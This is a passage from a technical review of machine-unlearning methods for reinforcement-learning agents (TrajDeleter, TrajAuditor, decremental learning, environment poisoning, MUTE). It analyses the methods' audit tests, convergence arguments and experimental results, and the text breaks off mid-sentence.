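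In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and Aboutalebi (2021) built an attack framework that accounts for the dependence between successive steps. They compared attacks on individual records with collective attacks and found that leakage depends significantly on how far the agent's learning has progressed. This complicates comparisons before and after unlearning, because the update also moves the agent to a different stage of training. An attack may therefore become less successful for reasons that have little to do with the removed data. An update of the same size that targets other data would provide a control.

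Offline agents need a different approach, according to *TrajDeleter*, because attacks designed for online training let the attacker collect fresh trajectories from the environment. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed one for a related problem, in which an institution wants to know whether someone trained an agent on its published dataset in breach of the license. A watermark doesn't help once the data is public, so *ORL-AUDITOR* instead treats cumulative rewards as a fingerprint of the training data. The auditor trains a group of "shadow" agents on the dataset, has them and the suspect agent estimate values along a recorded trajectory, and checks whether the suspect's estimates are consistent with the group's.

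### TrajAuditor

Training many shadow agents from scratch takes a long time. An operator who checks his own unlearning has an advantage over an outside auditor because he still has the agent from before the update. *TrajDeleter* introduces a test, *TrajAuditor*, that uses this original agent along with the unlearned agent, the Q-value estimates of both and the complete logs. A customer who wants to check whether a company has honored her request will normally have none of these.

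The operator first creates shadow agents by training the original agent a little further on the complete logs, including the forget set. The experiments used five shadow agents, each trained for 5,000 more steps, compared with a million for a full training run. These agents have certainly trained on the trajectory in question.

Next, the operator goes through the recorded states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ of that trajectory and collects each agent's estimates for the actions that it would itself take there:

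$$\vec Q^{\pi} = \big( Q^{\pi}(s_1, \pi(s_1)), \dots, Q^{\pi}(s_T, \pi(s_T)) \big).$$

For the shadow agents, this happens four times with a little random noise added to the states, which gives 20 value vectors. The noise is a substitute for training more shadow agents, which would take more compute.

The operator then measures how far each of the 20 vectors lies from their average, using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. For two equally long lists of numbers, one can sort both and average the differences between the pairs. (Sorting discards the order of the states, so two agents with the same values at opposite ends of a trajectory come out identical.) The unlearned agent's vector gets a distance $d_{\text{target}}$ in the same way. Finally, *Grubbs' test* determines whether this distance is an outlier, based on

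$$G = \frac{\left| d_{\text{target}} - \bar d \right|}{s_d},$$

where $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. If $G$ exceeds a critical value, TrajAuditor counts the trajectory as forgotten. Otherwise it counts the trajectory as still present.

#### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, the researchers retrained agents from scratch without 1, 5, 10 or 15 percent of the recordings, so they knew which trajectories each agent had used. Precision averaged 98.9 percent, meaning that almost all the trajectories TrajAuditor reported as present had been used in training. Recall averaged 80.3 percent, so it missed about a fifth of the trajectories the agents had trained on.

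Recall matters most when testing unlearning, because a trajectory the test misses counts as forgotten. With 80 percent recall, about 20 percent of the forget set would appear forgotten even if the operator did nothing. The lowest recall was 54 percent, for PLAS-P, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to recorded actions, on Hopper with 1 percent of the data removed. In that case, nearly half the trajectories would pass the test without any unlearning.

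*TrajDeleter* suggests that inaccuracies of this kind may explain why its method appeared to fail on PLAS-P agents, where TrajAuditor still detected 40.5 percent of that forget set. But low recall produces too few detections, and the test raised no false alarms on retrained PLAS-P agents in the same setting, so it is more likely that the unlearning failed.

The precision figure also flatters the test, because precision depends on the mix of cases. When an agent has trained on 99 percent of the trajectories, an auditor who reports every one of them as present achieves 99 percent precision. The published numbers point to an uneven mix. For Hopper agents trained with the algorithm TD3PlusBC on 95 percent of the logs, recall was 83.28 percent, and TrajAuditor wrongly reported 9.8 percent of the removed trajectories as present. With equal numbers of each kind, precision would be

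$$\frac{83.28}{83.28 + 9.8} \approx 89.5 \text{ percent},$$

but the paper gives 98.3. The rate of false alarms on retrained agents is therefore more informative. It was 9.8 percent at worst and zero in many settings.

The same retrained agents gave detection rates of 75 to 81 percent, depending on the robot, on the data kept in their training set, so TrajAuditor was not merely detecting that they came from a separate training run. Such a clear separation is surprising when the update errors hardly differ, and an independent replication would be worthwhile.

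The researchers also report that TrajAuditor takes 97.8 percent less time than ORL-Auditor and has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) 0.08 higher. They compared it with a version of TrajAuditor that trains its shadow agents from scratch and adds no noise, which they treat as equivalent to ORL-Auditor. The time saving over the original ORL-Auditor is therefore an estimate.

#### Any large change counts as forgetting

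TrajAuditor checks only whether the unlearned agent has moved away from agents that trained on the trajectory, not whether it has moved closer to agents that didn't. In the corridor, for example, the recorded run passes through cells 2 and 3, where the original cart's values are −2 and −1. For simplicity, we assume the shadow agents have almost exactly the same values.

| Agent | Values in cells 2 and 3 | Distance | Verdict |
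|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only in other corridors | −2, −1 | 0 | still present |
| Coin toss | −14, −8 | 9.5 | forgotten |
| Original, with 5 added to every Q-value | 3, 4 | 5 | forgotten |

The third agent has forgotten nothing about how to act. It takes the same action as the original in every cell, because adding a constant to all the Q-values does not change which is highest. The first agent fails the test because its values are correct in this corridor, even though it never trained there. In the robot experiments, retrained agents mostly passed, presumably because their learned estimates were less exact than the cart's.

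A damaged agent can also pass this kind of test. One baseline in *TrajDeleter* assigns random rewards to the forget set and then continues training. On Walker2D, with the IQL algorithm and 5 percent of the data to forget, the resulting agent had an average return of 1,426, compared with 4,365 after retraining. TrajAuditor detected only 3.5 percent of the forget set, which on its own would suggest nearly complete unlearning, so anyone who chose an agent by that figure alone would pick a badly damaged one.

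The risk is greatest when the unlearning method changes the same quantity that the test measures. TrajDeleter lowers the agent's Q-values in the states of the forgotten trajectories, and TrajAuditor checks whether the Q-values in those states have changed. For the Hopper agents trained with TD3PlusBC, TrajAuditor detected 7.2 and 9.8 percent of the two forget sets after retraining, but 0.0 percent of both after TrajDeleter. If retraining is the standard, the lower figures do not show better forgetting. The researchers acknowledge that poor performance on particular trajectories does not prove that an agent has forgotten them, and that their conclusions depend on the quality of the auditor.

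A second group of shadow agents, trained without the forget set, would make the test two-sided. To pass, the unlearned agent would have to fall outside the first group and inside the second. This requires the retraining that the one-group test avoids, but a researcher validating a new method can do it once, on a small problem, before operators rely on the one-group test.

### Relearning speed

None of these tests distinguishes removal from suppression. An update may change only the last step, which turns the network's representations into actions, and leave everything else in place. The agent then gets low returns and its value vectors look unfamiliar, but a little further training brings the old behavior back. The same limitation applies to tests that count how often a language-model agent exactly repeats an old action sequence.

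One can look for suppression by training the agent again on what it was supposed to forget and counting the updates $n$ it needs to reach its former return. The count means little without a reference, since an agent that never trained in a warehouse may also learn its way around quickly. A useful measure is the saving relative to a retrained agent:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

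If the unlearned agent needs 200 updates and the retrained agent needs 1,000, then $S = 0.8$, which suggests that much of the old knowledge survived. We would expect a value near 0 after real removal.

This comparison doesn't work when forgetting is defined as low return. The retrained cart in the corridor already goes right and needs no updates, so the fraction is undefined. A fairer design would put the retrained agent through the same unlearning procedure until both agents have equally low returns, and then train both on the forgotten environment. The main difference left between them would be whether they had trained there before.

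Slow relearning can also mislead, because its speed depends on the training method. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves and takes the right one with probability $p$. Policy-gradient training strengthens the network's preference for that move at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, because the agent has to try the move before it can learn that the move is rewarded. Imitation of recorded correct moves strengthens it at a rate proportional to $1-p$. If unlearning has reduced $p$ from 0.5 to 0.01, policy-gradient relearning starts about 25 times more slowly than it would at 0.5, while imitation starts about twice as fast. A convincing test would use both methods, because someone who tried only policy-gradient training might conclude that the knowledge was gone when the agent had merely stopped trying the move.

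*TrajDeleter* comes close to such an experiment. Its agents learned and unlearned the same trajectories up to ten times, and their average return stayed within 4 percent of the original agent's. But the paper measured the return after each cycle, not the speed of recovery. Each relearning phase lasted a million steps, as long as the original training, so any head start would have disappeared by then. Ye and colleagues mention that an agent can relearn a forgotten environment by treating it as a new one and fine-tuning, but they do not measure how long that takes.

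A test with partial data would give stronger evidence. The operator removes twenty trajectories, trains the unlearned agent again on one of them, and checks its behavior on the other nineteen. A retrained agent given the same single trajectory shows how much improvement comes from generalization. If the unlearned agent recovers more of the nineteen than the retrained agent does, the difference must come from something the unlearning update left behind.

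## Making an agent forget an environment

Two methods from Ye and colleagues make an agent perform badly in one environment but still well in others. *Decremental reinforcement learning* shrinks the agent's value estimates in the target environment. *Environment poisoning* retrains the agent in a falsified version of that environment. Both methods aim for low return there, rather than for the behavior of an agent retrained without the environment, because such an agent still did well in it.

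### Decremental reinforcement learning

The operator first has the agent take a fixed number of steps in the target environment, choosing each action uniformly at random. Each step yields a sample consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. The agent acts randomly because its trained policy would head straight for the goal, exploring little and producing few samples. If the environment is no longer available, the operator can use samples from the original training, provided they are labeled by environment.

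The operator then fine-tunes the network on a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) \rVert_\infty\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \not\sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s) \rVert_\infty\big].$$

The first term shrinks the value estimates for the states $S_u$ of the target environment. The second penalizes any change to the estimates for other states. Checking all of those states would take too long, so the operator evaluates the second term on a fixed sample spread evenly over the other environments.

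Neither term of the decremental loss contains a reward or a next state. As written, the loss uses only the states from the random walk, not the recorded actions or rewards. In ordinary Q-learning, rewards keep the estimates close to the returns the agent actually earns. The decremental loss has no such constraint, which helps explain an odd result.

### Values near zero, returns far below it

In the grid world, decremental reinforcement learning lowered the agent's return in the target environment from −44 to −273.5. If the double bars in the method's objective denote the largest absolute value, the first term pulls the estimates toward zero. Because the returns are negative, that should improve performance, but the agent performed much worse.

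The two facts are compatible because $Q$ means the policy's actual expected return in the definition of forgetting, but the network's output in the loss, and that output no longer has to match any return. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, the original estimates are −4 for stepping left and −2 for stepping right. The update raises the estimate for left because it has the larger absolute value. Once that estimate passes −2, the cart steps left, away from the dock. If training continues, the two estimates alternately move toward zero, and the choice between them becomes almost arbitrary. A cart that chooses arbitrarily in every cell has an average return of −14, even though its estimates are close to 0.

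If the bars instead denote the largest entry, the update lowers the estimate for right from −2 to −4, and then both estimates fall together without limit. The agent again ends up with almost no preference between the actions. Under either reading, the loss doesn't train the agent to prefer the worst action, so the result should look more like wandering than deliberate failure.

Even wandering isn't guaranteed, because the network computes both estimates from shared layers and can shift them together. Adding 3 to both, for example, turns −4 and −2 into −1 and 1. The largest absolute value falls from 4 to 1, but the cart still steps right. On the other reading of the loss, subtracting 100 from both estimates lowers the loss by 100 without changing any moves. A falling loss is therefore not evidence of forgetting, and the evidence for the method has to come from the measured returns.

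Ye and colleagues also argue that the training converges. They write the Q-learning target as $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ and the error as $\delta = y - Q(s, a)$, so that $Q = y - \delta$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y - \delta| \le \mathbb{E}\,|y| + \mathbb{E}\,|\delta|.$$

They reason that $\delta$ converges because ordinary deep Q-learning converges, and that $y$ converges because rewards are bounded. They conclude that the first term of their loss also converges.

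The argument fails for two reasons. First, results about ordinary Q-learning apply to training that reduces $\delta$, which the decremental loss does not do. Second, a bounded quantity need not converge. For example, a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 stays below 2 but never converges.

For the second term, they borrow a theorem about fitted Q-iteration, a procedure that repeatedly fits a network to fresh Q-learning targets:

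$$\lVert Q_i - Q^* \rVert_\infty \le \lVert \xi_{i-1} \rVert_\infty + \gamma \lVert Q_{i-1} - Q^* \rVert_\infty + \zeta \lVert Q_{i-1} \rVert_\infty.$$

Here $Q^*$ holds the optimal values, $\xi$ is the approximation error and $\zeta$ is a constant. Fine-tuning toward a fixed set of old estimates is a different procedure. Even where the theorem applies, it does not push the error to zero. If $\xi$ never exceeds $\bar\xi$ and the values never exceed $B$, applying the inequality again and again leaves an error of up to

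$$\frac{\bar\xi + \zeta B}{1 - \gamma},$$

which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100 times the error that a single round adds. A plot in which both terms level off during training is better support, although it shows only that the loss settles and not how the agent behaves.

### Environment poisoning

Environment poisoning falsifies the agent's experience without changing its learning rule. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it observes a manipulated next state $\hat s'$ instead of the real one. In the grid world, this can mean adding or removing obstacles or moving the goal.

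A second learner, the poisoner, chooses these changes. It has a decision process of its own, in which the "state" is the agent's current policy and an "action" is a change to the target environment's transitions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The poisoner picks a change. It starts at random and later takes the change with the highest estimated value, except in 10 to 20 percent of rounds, when it tries another.
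2. The agent trains in the altered environment with an ordinary algorithm such as deep Q-learning, which gives a new policy $\pi_i$.
3. The poisoner receives a reward and updates its strategy.

After a fixed number of rounds, the operator keeps the agent's latest policy. The poisoner's reward in round $i$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \lambda_1\, \Delta\big(\pi_i(s_i)\,\|\,\pi'(s_i)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{s \not\sim S_u} \sum_a \pi_i(s, a)\, r(s, a).$$

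The first part measures how much the action probabilities of the current policy $\pi_i$ and the updated policy $\pi'$ differ in the target environment, for instance by their KL divergence. The second part adds up rewards from a sample of states in the other environments. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two.

The first part rewards the agent for behaving differently, even if it performs no worse. For example, a cart could switch to an equally short route and arrive just as quickly.

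The second part has a more serious flaw, because it adds up immediate rewards and not returns. In the corridor every action costs 1, so each sampled state contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_i(s, a) \times (-1) = -1$$

whatever the policy does. A cart that finds the dock and a cart that never arrives get the same score. In the warehouse, where only the move into the dock earns anything, the sum depends entirely on what the cart does in the last cell before the dock. The term can detect damage only if the rewards themselves distinguish good moves from bad ones at most steps, as penalties for hitting obstacles would near those obstacles. Replacing $r(s, a)$ with an estimate of the return would fix this.

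Training in a falsified environment also doesn't necessarily make an agent fail in the real one. If the poisoner moves the corridor's dock to cell 0, the cart learns to go left and never reaches the dock in the real corridor. If the poisoner puts an imaginary box on an open floor, the cart learns a detour that takes two extra steps but still works without the box. Ye and colleagues support their choice of method with a bound on the difference between two policies' scores, and conclude that only the transition function can influence this difference. The bound suggests that transitions matter, but it does not show that the loop settles or that the final policy does badly once the false transitions are gone.

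The experiments varied the strength of the poison by changing how many of a state's eight dimensions the poisoner falsified, with three as the default. Ye and colleagues report that all their metrics fell as this number rose, which they interpret as better unlearning. A lower reward fits that interpretation, but a drop in the number of steps does not, because an agent that has forgotten an environment should need more steps there.

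### Inverting the loss or the reward

The baseline that did lower the return, retraining with a reversed loss on the target environment, uses the squared Q-learning error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2 & \text{if } s \in S_u, \\[4pt] +\frac{1}{|B|}\sum \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

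where $B$ is the batch of samples. Ye and colleagues describe the inverted part as minimizing the agent's reward. What it actually does is maximize the agent's prediction error, and the direction of that error depends on chance. Suppose the correct estimate for stepping right in cell 2 is −2. If the network starts at −2.1, the inverted loss pushes the estimate down and the cart starts to avoid the move. If it starts at −1.9, the loss pushes the estimate up and makes the right move even more attractive. Neither push has a natural stopping point. The baseline nevertheless caused a considerable loss of performance in the target environment and little elsewhere, perhaps because wildly wrong estimates in many states are enough to derail an agent sooner or later.

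A simpler idea is to flip the reward from $r$ to $-r$ in the target environment. Ye and colleagues reject this because they argue it would disrupt the reward structure behind the agent's decisions and so harm its behavior everywhere. They report no experiment to support this, and the argument is weak. Any update to shared weights can harm behavior in other environments, including the updates in both of their own methods, and an operator could combine flipped rewards with the same protective term that the decremental loss uses.

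Flipping the reward is the most direct way to pursue their definition, since maximizing the negative of the return minimizes the return. If the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in magnitude, the values also stay within $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the inverted loss is unbounded. In the corridor, flipping turns each reward of −1 into +1, and the cart learns to put off reaching the dock as long as possible. This behavior suggests privacy as a better objection, since a cart that always flees the dock reveals where the dock is.

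### Results in the target environment

In the grid world, the agent needed an average of 19.34 steps to finish in the target environment before decremental unlearning and 55.8 afterward. Results followed a similar pattern for poisoning, and for both methods in the simulated household and the three-dimensional maze, where the agent works from images.

The extra steps explain only part of the fall in reward. The average reward per step also fell, from about −2.3 before unlearning to −4.9 afterward, so the agent was also taking more heavily penalized actions, such as running into obstacles. The absolute level of the reward is hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues give an average of about 25 in the retained grid environments. Either the target environment was unusually hard for the agent from the start, or the two figures use different scales.

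A comparison with a random walk would have shown how much the agent forgot. If a random walk takes about 56 steps to finish in that grid, the agent now navigates no better than chance, but if it takes 200, the agent has kept much of its skill. This figure would have been easy to collect, because the first stage of the decremental method already moves the agent through the target environment at random. The tests on larger grids lack the same comparison. The difference in reward before and after unlearning grew as the grid grew from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, but this could be partly because a random walk takes longer in a larger grid.

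Both methods were much faster than retraining:

| Method | Forgetting 1 environment of 20 | Forgetting 10 environments of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decremental | 18.80 s | 64.83 s |
| Poisoning | 20.17 s | 73.56 s |
| Retraining without the target | 198.62 s | 746.25 s |
| Retraining with inverted loss | 196.97 s | 742.51 s |

The two new methods used about a tenth of the samples that retraining used, which probably accounts for most of the tenfold saving in time. The absolute saving is small because the grid-world agent is a tiny network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and retraining it takes only three minutes. To be useful in practice, the methods would have to keep their advantage on much larger agents, which the timings do not cover.

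In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues describe poisoning as more expensive but also more thorough than the decremental method. The extra cost in the table is 7 to 13 percent. The evidence for greater thoroughness comes mainly from a film recommender trained on the MovieLens ratings, where each user counts as one environment:

| | Accuracy, removed user | Reward, removed user | Accuracy, other users | Reward, other users |
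|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.07% | 41.42 | 91.52% | 39.90 |
| Decremental | 68.63% | 20.03 | 90.89% | 38.82 |
| Poisoning | 64.41% | 18.25 | 91.43% | 37.17 |

According to Ye and colleagues, the recommender now makes random suggestions to the removed user. Their network either recommends a film or doesn't, so random suggestions would be right about half the time. The recommender is right 64 to 69 percent of the time, so it may still retain some of the user's preferences, or it may have learned what most people like. It could also score this well by recommending every film to a user who enjoys two out of three.

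In a last experiment, an agent had to land an aircraft while avoiding obstacles. After unlearning with either method, it collided about three times as often. Ye and colleagues treat this as a safety risk that operators must weigh against privacy. It is also the intended outcome, because an agent made to perform badly at avoiding obstacles will hit them. Retraining would probably carry less of this risk, since obstacle avoidance learned at other sites carries over. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's recommendation of poisoning for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. The paper recommends it because its effects are stable as obstacles increase, but performance still drops.

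### Damage to the other environments

Over-unlearning showed up in a few places. After decremental unlearning in the grid world, the agent's steps and rewards also changed in two of the retained environments, numbers 18 and 19. After poisoning, they stayed almost the same there. Ye and colleagues suggest that the protective term in the decremental loss takes effect too late, and the formula supports them. At the start of fine-tuning, the new policy is identical to the old one, so

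$$\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s) \rVert_\infty = 0$$

in every state. Only the forgetting term drives the first update, and the protective term starts to push back once some damage has occurred.

There is a second cause, which more training would not remove. The loss assumes that a state belongs either to the target environment or to the others, but all the environments share one state space, and an agent that sees only its surroundings will meet the same open floor or the same corner in many of them. Suppose such an input has the old value $q_0$, and reduce the network's output to a single number $q$. If the input occurs with frequency $w_f$ in the forgetting sample and $w_r$ in the protective sample, it contributes

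$$w_f\,|q| + w_r\,|q - q_0|$$

to the loss. When $w_f$ is larger, the minimum is at $q = 0$, and when $w_r$ is larger, it is at $q = q_0$. There is no compromise in between: the more frequent use wins outright. One would therefore expect the damage to concentrate in environments that have many inputs in common with the target. Whether environments 18 and 19 resembled the target more than the rest did is not something the published results settle.

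Ye and colleagues argue that poisoning avoids the problem because the agent learns something new instead of erasing something old. They add that it can't cause catastrophic forgetting because it changes only the transitions, not the states, actions or rewards, so the distribution of the agent's inputs stays the same. But transitions determine which states an agent visits. Moving a goal or blocking an aisle changes where the cart spends its time, and so what it trains on. While it trains in the altered environment, it gets no practice in the others. The protective part of the formula affects only which change the poisoner picks next.

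The grid-world results are better than this reasoning would suggest, but in the recommender experiment poisoning reduced the other users' reward more than the decremental method did, by 2.73 points (7 percent) compared with 1.08 points (3 percent). It preserved their accuracy slightly better. Whether poisoning is the gentler method therefore depends on the experiment and the measure.

### When two owners have similar environments

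Over-unlearning becomes a security problem when the retained environment belongs to somebody else. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, considers an attacker who wants an agent to fail in a victim's environment. The attacker, who has access to that environment, contributes an identical or very similar one to the agent's training, for instance through a public collection of simulators, and later asks the operator to make the agent unlearn it.

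The attack worked against both methods. The average rewards in the grid world were:

| | Environment to be erased | Victim's environment | New test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.42 | 53.55 | 48.35 |
| Retraining | 52.05 | 51.53 | 44.13 |
| Decremental, identical copy | 41.38 | 42.21 | 43.36 |
| Poisoning, identical copy | 40.25 | 41.45 | 44.95 |
| Decremental, similar copy | 43.62 | 47.55 | 43.16 |
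| Poisoning, similar copy | 42.14 | 48.67 | 45.32 |

With an identical copy, the victim lost more than a fifth of the reward, nearly as much as the agent lost in the environment the attacker had asked to erase. No protective term can prevent this, because a policy that receives the same inputs in two environments acts the same way in both. With a similar copy, the victim still lost about a tenth. Performance in the new test environment also fell, but it fell about as much after retraining, so the unlearning updates probably didn't cause most of that loss.

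An operator who notices the copy could refuse the request, but refusing doesn't solve the problem when two honest companies run warehouses built to the same plan and only one of them leaves. If forgetting means low return, the operator must either deny the departing company's request or make the cart perform badly for the company that stays. The retraining standard avoids this conflict because it only requires removing the influence of the departing company's data. Training on the remaining company's data keeps the cart competent in both buildings.

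*Data Duplication* counts the retrained agent's 52.05 points in the erased environment as a failure to unlearn, and warns that the attacker could use this result to accuse the operator of dishonesty. The accusation would convince only a judge who expects a low return. If the operator promises to remove the influence of the data and says openly that the agent may still perform well, a high return is not evidence of dishonesty.

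### Continuous control, teams and networks of robots

Ye and colleagues say that their methods also work for agents with continuous actions, given a suitable learning algorithm, but they tested only discrete ones. The decremental loss would need adapting because it uses $\lVert Q(s) \rVert_\infty$, the largest absolute value in the list of Q-values for all available actions, and continuous actions such as steering angles can't all be listed. The operator would have to search for that maximum in each state or evaluate only the action that the policy would choose.

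Later work in continuous control makes a team of agents forget a convention instead of an environment. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove conventions such as one robot blocking a doorway so that another can pass, regardless of which robots fill the two roles. Their method, CARVE, identifies the decisions that make the convention more likely and trains the agents on alternatives that still earn reward. Unlike the decremental loss, it therefore gives the team something else to do. In a simulated flocking task with continuous movement, the highest rate at which testers could bring out the old convention fell from 0.793 to 0.222, and the team's return rose slightly.

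Their comparisons also show that an agent that fails completely can appear to have forgotten. In a cooking game, a warehouse and a foraging task, five of the alternative methods eliminated the convention completely but also reduced the return to zero. CARVE eliminated it too and kept a positive return in all three, though in the cooking game the return was only about half the original. Wu and colleagues test agents in unfamiliar starting positions and layouts and in swapped roles, and report the worst case. Similar tests would strengthen the evidence that an agent has forgotten an environment, because an agent that fails on average may still perform well from particular starting points.

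Another weakness of the grid-world experiments is that they measure the agent soon after the update. In *When Unlearning Fails*, Ding, Huang and Dong (2026) follow simulated robot arms that keep learning after a deletion request. Five clients share a model, collect new runs with it and train on the successful ones. A request can cover certain trajectories, one task or all of one client's data. The last case is the closest to a site owner leaving. Unlearning is difficult here because the deleted data has already shaped the policy that collected the remaining data.

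The researchers retrained a one-billion-parameter model without one client's data, but after eight more rounds of training, 80 percent of the forgotten behavior had returned. The figure was 16 percent in a reference network that had never been exposed to that data, even indirectly. Deleting the client's recordings and retraining on everything else therefore left most of their influence in place. Ding and colleagues propose MUTE, which tracks which version of the model collected each run. It uses this record to exclude or down-weight the runs that the deleted data influenced most, and it also applies an unlearning update to the model. MUTE reduced the share of the behavior that returned to 12 percent, but the robots succeeded in only 40.5 percent of their tasks, compared with 49.3 percent for the reference network.

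For single trajectories, the same behavior returned at a rate of 62 percent even in the reference network, and MUTE reduced that rate to 32 percent. The robots would have learned most of the returning behavior anyway. Similarly, a cart that has forgotten one warehouse but keeps training in twenty others can relearn how to find a dock in any of them.

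## Removing chosen trajectories from an agent trained on recorded data

A hospital that trained a treatment policy on patient records can't use either method for forgetting an environment. Decremental reinforcement learning starts by having the agent act randomly in the environment to be forgotten, and no hospital will give patients random treatments. Stored samples labeled by environment don't help, because the hospital is a single environment and the request is to forget only a few of its patients. Environment poisoning requires an environment whose transitions the operator can alter. The hospital could rewrite the recorded transitions, but the agent could never act in the altered environment, so the poisoner would get no feedback.

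The operator can still delete recordings, change the rewards in them, or update the agent's networks directly. All three are risky when the agent can't interact with its environment. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will eventually try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't test actions missing from the logs. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or deliberately underestimate the value of other actions.

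### Pushing values in two directions

*TrajDeleter* introduces a method for this setting. It starts from a copy of the trained agent, which consists of a policy and a *critic*, a second network that estimates Q-values. In the first phase, called forgetting, the operator repeatedly draws equal numbers of trajectories from the retain set $D_r$ and the forget set $D_f$. Each update changes the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase the objective $J$ given earlier, the average Q-value in retained states minus $\lambda$ times the average Q-value in forgotten states. The policy gradient is

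$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_r,\, a \sim \pi'}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_f,\, a \sim \pi'}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi'(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the action's Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, stepping right is worth −2 and stepping left −4. A cart that steps right nine times out of ten averages −2.2, so the advantages are +0.2 and −1.8. If the cell comes from a retained trajectory, the update makes stepping right more likely. If it comes from a forgotten one, the minus sign reverses the update and the cart learns to step left.

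After each policy update, the critic trains on the complete logs with their real rewards. This improves on the decremental loss, which lets value estimates drift away from any reward. Here the value of a forgotten state should fall only because the agent chooses worse actions there. But throughout this phase, the critic still trains on the recordings that somebody wants deleted.

The experiments use $\lambda = 1$, so the two opposing pushes on a state cancel when it is equally common in both sets. Only states that are more common in the forgotten trajectories get a net push toward bad actions. This limits the damage to shared behavior, but it also leaves little net push when the two sets are similar.

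### Convergence training and its theorem

The second phase uses only retained trajectories. It reduces the difference between the new critic and the fixed original one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D_r}\Big[\big\lVert Q^{\pi'}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \big\rVert_2\Big],$$

while the policy keeps moving toward higher-valued actions. This should repair the instability that the opposing pushes cause. But the original critic learned from the forget set too. Because Q-learning passes value backward, its estimate for a retained state may depend on a reward that only a forgotten trajectory ever reached. Convergence training copies that estimate into the new critic, whereas a retrained agent would never have had it.

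*TrajDeleter* supports this phase with a theorem that assumes the logs cover a wide range of states. Let $\mu(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ in the logs and $\nu(s)$ its frequency under any policy that arises during training. The theorem requires

$$\frac{\nu(s)}{\mu(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Every state that any policy can reach must therefore appear in the logs. Deletion makes this requirement harder to meet, because states that appear only in forgotten trajectories are missing from the data for the second phase. The forgetting phase may also steer the agent toward actions that are not in the logs.

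Even if the assumption holds, the theorem gives little support for convergence training, which has to be justified by experiments. The theorem's bound on the distance to the optimal values $Q^*$ is the same fitted Q-iteration inequality as in the convergence argument for decremental reinforcement learning, with $C$ in place of $\zeta$. Both frequency distributions add up to 1, so $C$ can't be smaller than 1, and each round adds at least the largest Q-value to the bound. The bound therefore never shows that the error becomes small. A proof of convergence to $Q^*$ would also show that the method fails to unlearn, because an agent with the optimal values acts well in the forgotten states.

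### Results on three simulated robots

The experiments cover Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, with about two million recorded steps for each robot, and six offline algorithms (BEAR, BCQ, CQL, IQL, PLAS-P and TD3PlusBC). The researchers removed 1 or 5 percent of the trajectories using 8,000 forgetting steps and 2,000 convergence steps, while retraining took a million steps. Two baselines also ran for 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning continued ordinary training on the retain set, and the random-reward method replaced the rewards in the forget set before further training.

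The table averages over the six algorithms and both removal rates. "Detected" is the share of the forget set that the paper's own audit, TrajAuditor, still reported as present.

| Method | Detected: Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Return: Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3,276 | 5,834 | 3,702 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 3,402 | 5,850 | 3,509 |
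| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 3,464 | 5,770 | 2,449 |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 3,405 | 6,051 | 3,745 |

By this measure, TrajDeleter removed 92.7, 99.5 and 90.5 percent of the targets. It took 3.2 to 3.4 minutes, compared with 199 to 223 minutes for retraining. The paper reports that returns differed from those of retrained agents by 2.2, 0.9 and 1.6 percent, but in its detailed table TrajDeleter's average returns are 0 to 6 percent higher than those from retraining. Individual results vary more. With 1 percent removed, BEAR agents on Walker2D had a return of 2,265 after TrajDeleter and 3,181 after retraining.

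On average, the agents' returns didn't fall after unlearning, so it is unclear whether the method changed how they act. Because the forget set and the retain set probably pass through similar states, an agent that now made poor decisions in the forgotten states should also do worse in ordinary test runs. The method may have changed the critic's estimates enough to pass the audit, which uses only those estimates, while barely changing the agents' actions. *TrajDeleter* doesn't confirm or rule out this explanation, because it doesn't report which actions the agents took in the forgotten states.

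Fine-tuning leaves much of the forget set detectable because it does not train the agent against that data, and similar retained trajectories support the same behavior. Exceptions included IQL agents on Half-Cheetah, where fine-tuning alone reduced detection to zero, so the more elaborate method could not reduce it further.

Random rewards are a blunt tool. The researchers drew them uniformly between the lowest and highest rewards in the logs, so a trajectory that had earned less than the midpoint became more attractive on average. Some algorithms also imitate recorded actions whatever they earned. TD3PlusBC, for instance, maximizes

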